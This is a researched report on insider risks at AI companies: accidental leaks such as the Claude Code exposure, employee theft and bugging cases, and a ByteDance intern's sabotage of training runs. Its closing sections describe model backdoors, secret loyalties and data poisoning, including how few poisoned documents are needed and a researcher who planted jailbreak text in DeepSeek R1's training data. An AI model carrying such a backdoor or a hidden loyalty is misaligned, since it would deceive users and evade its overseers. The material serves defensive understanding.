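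Many of the files were unused images and logos. Others included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet released, and details of a private retreat for chief executives. Quartz credits Nolan with finding the files, which two security researchers then examined at her request. Anthropic closed access to the files the day she told the company about them. It hasn't said how long they were open, and no one has shown that anybody else downloaded them.

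Days later, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Customers normally receive a compressed version of the program that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88 also contained a debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held the original code in nearly 2,000 files.

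The developer Chaofan Shou was the first to point this out publicly. Npm's records, collected in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (hari7261, 2026), show that the faulty version appeared at 22:36 UTC on March 30 and its replacement about 25 hours later. The official exposure therefore probably lasted about a day, but its length hardly mattered because people copied the code within hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one copy had more than 82,000 forks (further copies made by GitHub users).

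Anthropic then asked GitHub to remove the copies. Its notice took down about 8,100 repositories, including legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had chosen to publish, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). The company said this was an accident too.

The Claude Code leak is the case with the clearest evidence that outsiders obtained the material. It contained no model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. But the code provides much of what makes a model useful as an agent, and competitors could read about dozens of features that seemed finished but had not shipped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, judges this leak potentially more damaging than the draft announcement.

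### Chatbots and shared links

Samsung's semiconductor division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, Korean press reports described three incidents. Two engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, one to fix a fault and the other to improve the program. A third employee had pasted in the text of a recorded meeting to turn it into minutes.

Samsung discovered the incidents itself. It first limited the length of prompts, then in May banned such tools on company devices. The information had gone to OpenAI, and Samsung could not be sure of getting it deleted. This exposed the code less than posting it on a public website would have, and nobody has shown that another ChatGPT user ever saw it. Many companies now pay for chatbots under contracts that restrict what the provider may do with their data, but those contracts don't cover employees'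 personal accounts.

A document that opens for "anyone with the link" can also spread further than its owner expects, because people forward the link, paste it into other documents and sometimes post it in public, where search engines can find it. In July 2026, at least 200 shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's results, some with health details, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. These belonged to Claude's users, not Anthropic's staff. The best-known case of open working documents in the AI industry involves Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

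Such material is also getting easier to find. Nolan points out that coding agents can search public storage and write scripts that pick out interesting file names, work that used to take a person with some skill and patience.

### How common careless exposure is

GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated summary. That is about 80,000 a day and 34 percent more than the year before. The total includes secrets from hobby projects and students' homework, and it is a poor guide to how much damage each secret could do. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells tools to address it.

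One analysis found secrets, such as access keys, about twice as often in code written with AI assistance as in other code. The assistants may reproduce bad practices from their training data. But people who use them may also build more programs that connect to online services, which need keys, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the assistants cause.

Wiz reported in November 2025 that 65 percent of 50 leading private AI companies had leaked working secrets on GitHub. Wiz sells security products, but it checked that the secrets were real. A company that leaked one minor key counts the same in this figure as one that leaked access to its unreleased models.

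Security companies pay for the most widely quoted survey of insider incidents of every kind, which comes from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In the 2025 edition, sponsored by the insider risk company DTEX, 55 percent of incidents came from negligence or mistakes, 25 percent from malicious insiders and 20 percent from stolen credentials. The average organisation lost $17.4 million a year, about half of it to negligence or mistakes. The three causes accounted for almost the same shares of incidents in the 2022 edition, which Proofpoint sponsored.

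These percentages depend on who takes part and on how Ponemon sorts the incidents. It interviews staff only at organisations that have had a serious insider incident, so the survey can't show how common such incidents are at other organisations, and the average loss would be lower if it included organisations without one. The costs are the organisations' own estimates. Ponemon classes cases where an employee gives a password to a phisher as stolen credentials, but many of them would be accidents under CISA's definition, which could raise the careless share to as much as 75 percent.

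The survey also covers many industries and doesn't report AI companies separately. Malicious insiders have a reason to hide what they do, while anyone can find an exposed key, so the true share of malicious incidents may be larger than 25 percent, though nobody knows by how much.

### What each control would have stopped

Many companies scan code for keys before it leaves the developer's computer. This is the best time to scan, because a key that never becomes public doesn't need replacing. Scanners look for text that resembles a known type of key, so they miss unusual keys and flag harmless strings. A similar check can block a software release that contains a file not on an approved list. This would have caught the debugging file in Claude Code.

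Scanning does little good if nobody acts on the results. Microsoft's scanner had found the storage link, but the finding was wrongly dismissed as a false alarm. GitGuardian found the first xAI key in March and warned one person, who either missed the warning or didn't act on it. Alerts should also go to a team that can cancel the key without waiting for the developer. Outsiders need a way to reach that team. GitGuardian recommends publishing a security contact in a standard file on the company's website, which xAI had not done.

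Keys that expire limit the damage from leaks that scanning misses. If the first xAI key had lasted a week, it would have stopped working more than seven weeks before xAI cancelled it. A week is still plenty of time for someone who searches GitHub automatically to find it. Microsoft recommends that storage links last an hour or less.

The link in the Microsoft case expired after 15 months, and someone renewed it for 30 years. The researchers had a practical reason to choose a long period, because a link that expired after an hour would have been useless on a public download page. Wiz's suggestion of a separate storage account for public files suits this work better than a short expiry, because the link could then last for decades without exposing anyone's backups.

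Safe defaults help because people forget things. Suppose staff upload 3,000 private files to a system like Anthropic's, where files are public by default, and remember to make them private 99 percent of the time. They would leave 30 files public, with no sign of the mistake. If files were private by default, someone who forgot to publish an image would see a gap on the web page and fix it. But private defaults make extra work for everyone who shares files legitimately, and people who find a default annoying tend to look for a way around it.

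Fast reporting matters as much after a careless exposure as after phishing, and fear of blame may delay it in the same way. After the Claude Code leak, Boris Cherny, who created the product, said the person involved still had the company's full trust. Lean Blog (2026) reports that nobody lost their job. This response is sensible, but it's hard to judge from public cases how well it works, because a key that an employee reports within minutes rarely becomes news.

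### Whether "human error" explains these incidents

Anthropic attributed both exposures to "human error". Cherny instead blamed the process, the culture or the infrastructure, writing that it's "never an individual's fault", ITPro reported. The release process had a few manual steps, and the team got one wrong. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, blamed "process errors" linked to the speed of Claude Code's releases, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*.

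Both explanations can be true, because a badly designed process can make a person's mistake more likely. The right remedy depends on which was the main cause. Retraining or replacing the person should prevent a repeat if the main cause was carelessness, but if it was the process, the next person will eventually make the same mistake.

The record mostly supports the second view. Claude Code's source had already leaked in a similar way in February 2025, and any changes Anthropic made afterwards did not prevent the 2026 leak. Two different people published xAI keys within five months. Caturegli took that repetition as a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". This is harsher than Cherny's wording, but both blame the organisation.

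Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone at Anthropic had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied it. The release process looks weak whoever is right, because either one person could bypass the safeguards or the safeguards were in use and let half a million lines of source code through.

Individuals still bear some responsibility, including whoever chose 2051 as the new expiry date for the Microsoft link and any developer who ignores a clear warning about an exposed key. Blaming the process can also become an excuse if the company never says who will change it. Cherny said that Anthropic had already improved the automation and had more changes on the way. Automation removes the step that someone can forget, but an error in an automated release would repeat with every version until somebody noticed.

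## Theft and spying by employees

Most of what the public knows about malicious insiders at AI companies comes from court papers, which prosecutors and employers write to win a case, leaving out whatever doesn't help. A jury has tested the evidence in only one of the three best-documented cases, Linwei Ding's at Google. The claims against Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, are allegations.

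### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs machine learning on GPUs, a type of chip, in Google's data centres. Google limited its most sensitive chip and cluster documents to staff whose jobs involved them. Ding's job did, so he had authorised access.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the most detailed account of his method. Between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023, he copied text from confidential files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files this way. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. None of the indictment's seven categories of trade secrets consisted of model weights.

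Ding was also hiding two other jobs. In June 2022, Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from that October, and used some of that time to meet its investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He went to China that autumn to look for investors, and while he was away a colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google's entrance on three days in December. The colleague later told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office.

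Google had a system for comparing badge scans with login locations, which was meant to raise an alert when someone appeared to be in two places. According to the indictment, however, what Google noticed first was an upload. Events then moved quickly:

1. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China, to a second personal account.
2. On December 8, he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files.
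3. On December 14, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.
4. On December 26, he resigned.
5. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

The FBI searched Ding's home the day before the flight. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at the trial showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing a statement that he no longer had them.

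About 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. Google logged its employees' transfers to personal cloud storage throughout, so it probably had the evidence for most of that time but no reason to look at it until December 8. If it had searched the older logs that day instead of relying on Ding's word, it could have cut off his access three weeks earlier.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

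On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. It reached its verdict in three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Trade secret theft and economic espionage both involve a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, or knew that the act would do so. The maximum sentence is 10 years per count for theft and 15 for espionage.

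Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating breaches of Google's staff rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Prosecutors had to prove that Google had protected the information, which helps explain why the indictment describes the company's guards, cameras and logging in such detail. The jury accepted that Google had protected it.

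The espionage counts did not stand. Judge Vince Chhabria had doubted them for months, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* quotes him calling part of the government's case a "real stretch". Prosecutors had a Zhisuan memo about selling services to Chinese government agencies and universities, and Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. The problem was that both dated from December 2023, and he had made the main uploads by May.

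Before the trial, Chhabria ruled that the memo was enough to support the charge, Courthouse News reported. After hearing the evidence, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on August 20, 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria saw no sign that Ding meant to give that government the secrets, or that Ding's colleagues in China worked for it. MLex reported that he called the case a rare one in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

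Ding's theft convictions stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

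The US government can also impose sanctions on those who profit from stolen secrets, without a jury trial. On October 19, it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme that had backed Zhisuan. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result, the law firm Sidley wrote in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, after prosecutors dropped that case in July.

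### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li was an early xAI engineer who worked on its Grok models. In a civil suit filed in August 2025, xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. According to the complaint, he renamed and compressed files and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying.

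xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11 in a review of its security logs, 17 days after the event. It also says that Li admitted taking files, in writing and at a meeting with his lawyer present. If so, the case has unusually direct evidence, but the only public description of the admission comes from the company suing him.

In September 2025, the court temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the employer while a case is pending. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described what departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to file a new version. Neither ruling settled whether Li took what xAI alleges.

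### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had previously worked at Meta, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He had access to the building but was not authorized to enter that room, which only executives and their assistants could book.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's account. About six weeks before the recorder was installed, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant for OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a recorder. Prosecutors attribute those requests to Alfozan, and the complaint doesn't charge his wife.

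On September 30, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the room's television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had shown Alfozan nearby on ten days that month.

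OpenAI worked with the FBI instead of confronting Alfozan. A camera installed in the room by October 5 filmed him checking behind the television that day. He also left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his identity card and a second recording board in it, and removed the board. Alfozan later sent the company a list of things missing from the bag, which included cash, sunglasses and a power bank, but no circuit board.

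The FBI arrested him on October 9. Prosecutors say that he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12.

Alfozan faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act, not an espionage charge, for "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge covers attempts, which matters because investigators may have no recording. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has set the trial for January 20, 2027.

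In arguments over bail, prosecutors have nevertheless raised the possibility that a foreign state was involved. They said a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan and had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk.

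His wife and son had by then left the country. Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for their tickets and that, after a cancellation, a member of the Saudi military booked new ones. The defence says this man is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A relative's help would be far less suspicious than a stranger's, but it wouldn't explain the government's payment.

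On November 24, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan had to pay half himself, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. The next day, prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan's lawyer says he is obeying the conditions of his release.

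The single charge covers only the recorder, and it is disputed whether he took anything else. OpenAI first said that it saw no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. On November 24, Engadget reported that prosecutors alleged he had uploaded material to Dropbox and photographed files. Both statements can be true, because an employee may misuse files he was entitled to open, and investigators may have learned more since October.

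Alfozan's defence says that prosecutors have admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

### The three cases compared

| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI (alleged) | Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) |
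| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access held | Chip and cluster designs, through his job | Confidential files, through his job | The building, but not the conference room |
| Method | Copied text and uploaded it to a personal account | Copied files to personal storage | Hid a recorder behind a television |
| Concealment | Undisclosed jobs, badge scans by a colleague, false statement about deletion | Renamed files, deleted logs | Hidden device, chatbot account linked to his wife |
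| Discovery | A later upload, then news of his conference talk | Review of security logs | Staff found the device |
| Delay | About 19 months | 17 days | About two days |
| Legal position | Seven theft convictions, just under a year in prison, appeal pending | Civil suit, temporary work restriction | One charge, not-guilty plea, trial set for January 2027 |

The differences in delay are weak evidence of which company has the best security. Anyone tidying the room might find a recorder, while an upload by an engineer who handles such files every day looks much like normal work. The room searches attributed to Alfozan would also have looked ordinary in August, since employees at a large company often look for meeting rooms.

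It is fairer to compare what each company did once it was suspicious. Google questioned Ding and let him keep his access, which gave him three weeks to download files and plan his departure. OpenAI watched quietly and involved the FBI, and the arrest came three days before the flight. Watching is also risky, because the suspect stays in the building. It worked here partly because OpenAI had already removed or disabled the recorder, or at least had every reason to. A company that suspects someone of copying files can't safely wait nine days unless it can also block the copying without alerting the suspect.

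### Motives

The evidence of motive is clearest for Ding. In a June ruling, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). One Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Rongshu offered him about $14,800 a month, or $178,000 a year, which is not high for an experienced engineer at Google, so salary alone probably didn't attract him. The offer also included a bonus, shares and a senior title, and as Zhisuan's founder he could hope for much more.

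His motive may also have changed over time. The first known upload came about three weeks before the first email about Rongshu that prosecutors cite. He may already have been discussing the job, or he may have started collecting files without a definite plan. He told Google he wanted a record of his own work. That was misleading in his case, but it could easily be true of other people who copy files before changing jobs. Employees who think of the code as partly their own may not feel like thieves, but Google's contract gave them no right to it, and copying files can lead to a trade-secret case even if nobody ever uses them.

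Li's alleged motive involves a job offer from a rival. Such an offer creates a temptation even when the rival asks for nothing, because the new employee wants to be useful quickly. This is one reason the court could find the claims against Li serious enough for a temporary order and still dismiss the complaint against OpenAI.

Grievance is not central to any of the three cases. It may matter more for sabotage than for theft, because an angry employee can hurt the company more directly by damaging something than by taking files to a competitor.

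In a well-known case of recruitment by a foreign state, US prosecutors in 2019 accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of acting for Saudi Arabia. Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, had received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

Prosecutors say Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter running, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government. Twitter questioned him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has not stood trial in the United States.

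The Twitter case shows that a state can get what it wants from a technology company through fairly ordinary staff. Abouammo was not a senior engineer, and Alzabarah's job did not involve reading users' private data. The evidence of recruitment was strong because investigators could trace the money. The public allegations about Alfozan, by contrast, describe contacts, job approaches and plane tickets. An AI engineer with good connections at home may receive such approaches without being a spy, and a prince who wants to build an AI industry has an obvious reason to recruit him openly.

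Prosecutors haven't settled on a motive for Alfozan. They wrote in October that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. The Ding case shows the risk of guessing at this stage. The jury accepted that Ding had a state motive, but a judge who had heard the same evidence rejected it, though Google's loss was the same either way. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China.

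### What caught thieves show about the others

Known cases of theft overrepresent clumsy thieves because careful ones are caught less often. Suppose 20 employees steal secrets from AI companies in a year. Ten are clumsy and have a 50 percent chance of being caught, while ten are careful and have a 5 percent chance. On average, the companies would catch 5 clumsy thieves and 0.5 careful ones. About nine in ten known cases would then involve clumsy thieves, although half of all the thieves were careful.

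The known cases look clumsy. Ding pitched his company at a public conference while still employed by Google, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Google didn't notice it for 19 months. If Ding had stopped uploading in May 2023 and resigned quietly that summer, Google might never have searched his history. His case is probably the best public evidence that other thefts have gone undetected, though it is only one case from 2023, and Google may have improved its monitoring since.

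Even when a company discovers a theft, it may never become a public case. The company may settle privately, for instance because a trial would mean discussing the secret in court, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. The FBI calls the protection of American AI one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, so it is likely to look hardest where it suspects a foreign link. These cases are therefore weak evidence for vetting staff by nationality.

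Employees can take some of the most valuable information without transferring any files. An engineer who remembers which training methods failed can save a new employer months of work. The law protects specific secrets that someone remembers, but proving that they used one is much harder than producing a log of 1,000 uploads. Engineers are also free to use their general skills in a new job, and California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

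It is therefore impossible to estimate from these cases how often employees steal. But they show that an ordinary engineering job can give someone enough access to steal, and that a company can have evidence of a theft for a year without reading it.

These cases are weaker evidence about the theft of model weights, which none of the three men is known to have taken. A large model's weights take up far more storage than a thousand PDFs, so an employee would find it harder to move them unnoticed. This is some reason to think that no insider thefts of weights are known partly because such thefts are rare, at least at companies that watch for large transfers.

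## Sabotage of training runs and models from inside

Monitoring for large transfers won't catch an employee who sabotages a model from inside, since nothing leaves the company. The damage can also look like an ordinary fault, because training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks and some of them regularly fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a figure quoted in 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a Chinese commentary. That is about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days even without sabotage.

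A change that makes a model slightly worse is harder to spot than a stopped training run, because researchers expect many of their experiments to disappoint.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with colleagues' model training. Tian, a graduate student, had worked there for three years. ByteDance confirmed the interference that October, after the story spread on Chinese social media. It said that online services and other commercial projects were unaffected, TechNode reported. According to an internal notice of November 5, summarised in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), Tian was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, and attacked its training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code.

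Posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips, and Fortune (2024) repeated a rumour that it had caused losses of up to $10 million. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated but gave no figure of its own. The closest thing to a company estimate is its lawsuit, which asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A company suing for damages has little reason to understate its losses, so ByteDance probably couldn't have proved losses close to $10 million.

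The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The court also took away his intern pay, which may be included in the 500,000 yuan, because Tian says that sum equals his three years' pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

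Tian admits that he interfered, but there are three different accounts of how much.

| Account | Period | What he affected | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance's notice | June and July 2024 | The team's research projects | Wrote and altered code |
| Tian, on a podcast in October 2026 | About ten days | One intern's jobs, about five times | Used a program, written with ChatGPT's help, to stop or freeze them |
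| Former colleagues, in a statement hours later | March to July 2024 | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku | Changed shared software and files so that the faults looked random |

Tian says the other intern had been taking colleagues' chips and shutting down their jobs, and that their manager did nothing. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him describing his response as fighting violence with violence.

The former colleagues say that Goku, a video model, at first broke down every day or two and later couldn't run for more than two or three hours. Goku started with about as many chips as Tian's project, which had more than a thousand. If these figures are right, the early breakdowns were about as frequent as expected for a healthy run, based on Meta's figures. The later ones were perhaps twenty times as frequent, though the excess may have been smaller because Goku received more chips over time.

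According to the statement, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause, while Tian attended their meetings and adjusted his code based on what they were checking. A 2024 rumour also described him attending such meetings and "pretending to be clueless", and former colleagues now support it under their own names. 凤凰网科技 counted three named witnesses and 虎嗅 five. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) points out that this is still one side's account. Tian had not responded to its technical details by October 15.

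The statement says the team found the cause by chance. On July 30, a colleague looking into a faulty job noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used the machine. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, another colleague found what appeared to be more sabotage code in Tian's personal folder.

### What an intern could change

Controls against theft limit who can read files, but a saboteur needs to be able to change them. Tian didn't need a stolen password to reach his colleagues' work. He could log in to machines they used for training, the group kept files in shared storage that everyone's jobs could read, and his colleagues relied on files he supplied, including text data for LlamaGen.

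Tian's seniority probably helped too. Interns led several of the group's projects, and he had been there longer than any other intern. Nobody would find it strange that he had logged in to a shared machine, while a new intern editing other people's files might have attracted questions.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage of this kind wastes time and chips. An insider could also leave the training run working normally but change what the model does. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

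The mildest form of subversion is a political slant, which testers can find by asking about the same subjects repeatedly. Attackers can already build backdoors, which are harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on government software. It then does what the attacker wants, such as writing code with hidden flaws.

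A model with a secret loyalty pursues one person's or group's interests in whatever work it is given, without needing a trigger, and hides that it is doing so. Banerjee and Aarne thought models at the time lacked the ability to scheme in this way but might gain it soon. Models have advanced considerably during 2026, so that judgement may already be out of date.

An outsider can also plant a backdoor. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. The paper gives this as its example of a real attack, but it gives no example of an insider planting a backdoor or secret loyalty. It also leaves out faults introduced into the training infrastructure, though it calls them quite plausible, so we can learn little from the ByteDance case about the more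 serious attacks.

In the paper's opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers phish engineers at an AI company and use their accounts to learn how it filters training data. They then fill public repositories with altered code that the filters will miss.

### Why insiders are "moderately likely"

Banerjee and Aarne call insiders "moderately likely" to attack a model's integrity, though they consider states the most likely attackers. Insiders already have access, and they know the systems and where monitoring is weak. They could be motivated by ideology or a grievance, or recruited by a foreign state.

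Insiders also have an advantage in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how the model behaves. The data for this stage is mostly private, so an outsider usually can't alter it. An insider can study the filters and then write data that passes them. Companies also probably check post-training data less strictly than text from the public internet.

However, an insider risks prison and a lawsuit, which keeps the rating at "moderately". The legal threat is somewhat uncertain because, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no US court has tested whether the main computer crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them.

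The ByteDance case also suggests that deterrence may be weak. By October 2026, Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up valued at $200 million, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). He told the podcast that the affair had, realistically, made him better known. However, his prize-winning research was a major reason for the investment, and a court might treat a planted backdoor far more severely.

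The rating is a judgement, not an estimate from past incidents. Banerjee and Aarne also rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, though less likely than states to succeed, so the same rating covers very different attackers.

The paper raises particular concern about executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who would review it. If a company suddenly gained a much more capable model, its leaders might be tempted to make that model loyal to themselves. The paper cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of concentrated power without accountability.

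In those cases, executives deceived the public for years, but none of the cases involved an AI model. An executive would usually need engineers to do the work, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. This protection would weaken if AI agents took over more of the training. Junior engineers, by contrast, have direct access to data and weights but little power to stop an investigation. They also attract less attention than executives.

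### How little altered data is enough

Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor with 250 altered documents. That was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), so larger models didn't need proportionally more. Another study, of 24 models, found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of altered data faster than smaller ones.

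Filtering helps less than one might expect. If a filter removes a share d of the altered documents, the attacker has to insert:

250 / (1 − d)

For 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 99 percent of them, an attacker must plant 25,000. If the filter catches 99.9 percent, the attacker must plant 250,000. At about 1,150 tokens (pieces of words) per document, 250,000 documents come to some 290 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be about 0.0003 percent of the training data for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 surviving documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. They also assume the filter never removes good data. If it removed even 1 percent of that data, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

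Two other experiments suggest that altered data may not look suspicious. In one, called Phantom Transfer, researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which behaviour it planted, but the model still couldn't pick out the altered samples. In the other, models learned a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

These results don't show that someone could plant a secret loyalty in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that altering public data gives an attacker enough control for that, which is one reason to pay more attention to insiders.

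### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing power.

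Traditional methods for detecting backdoors don't solve the problem for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call these methods obsolete for such models. Removing backdoors is also an unsolved problem, since a developer who has found one and trained against it can't be sure that nothing remains.

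A model can also develop something like a backdoor by accident. One trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to detect grass instead of cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone put it there, and a company could accuse an engineer of sabotage when the cause was a flaw in the data.

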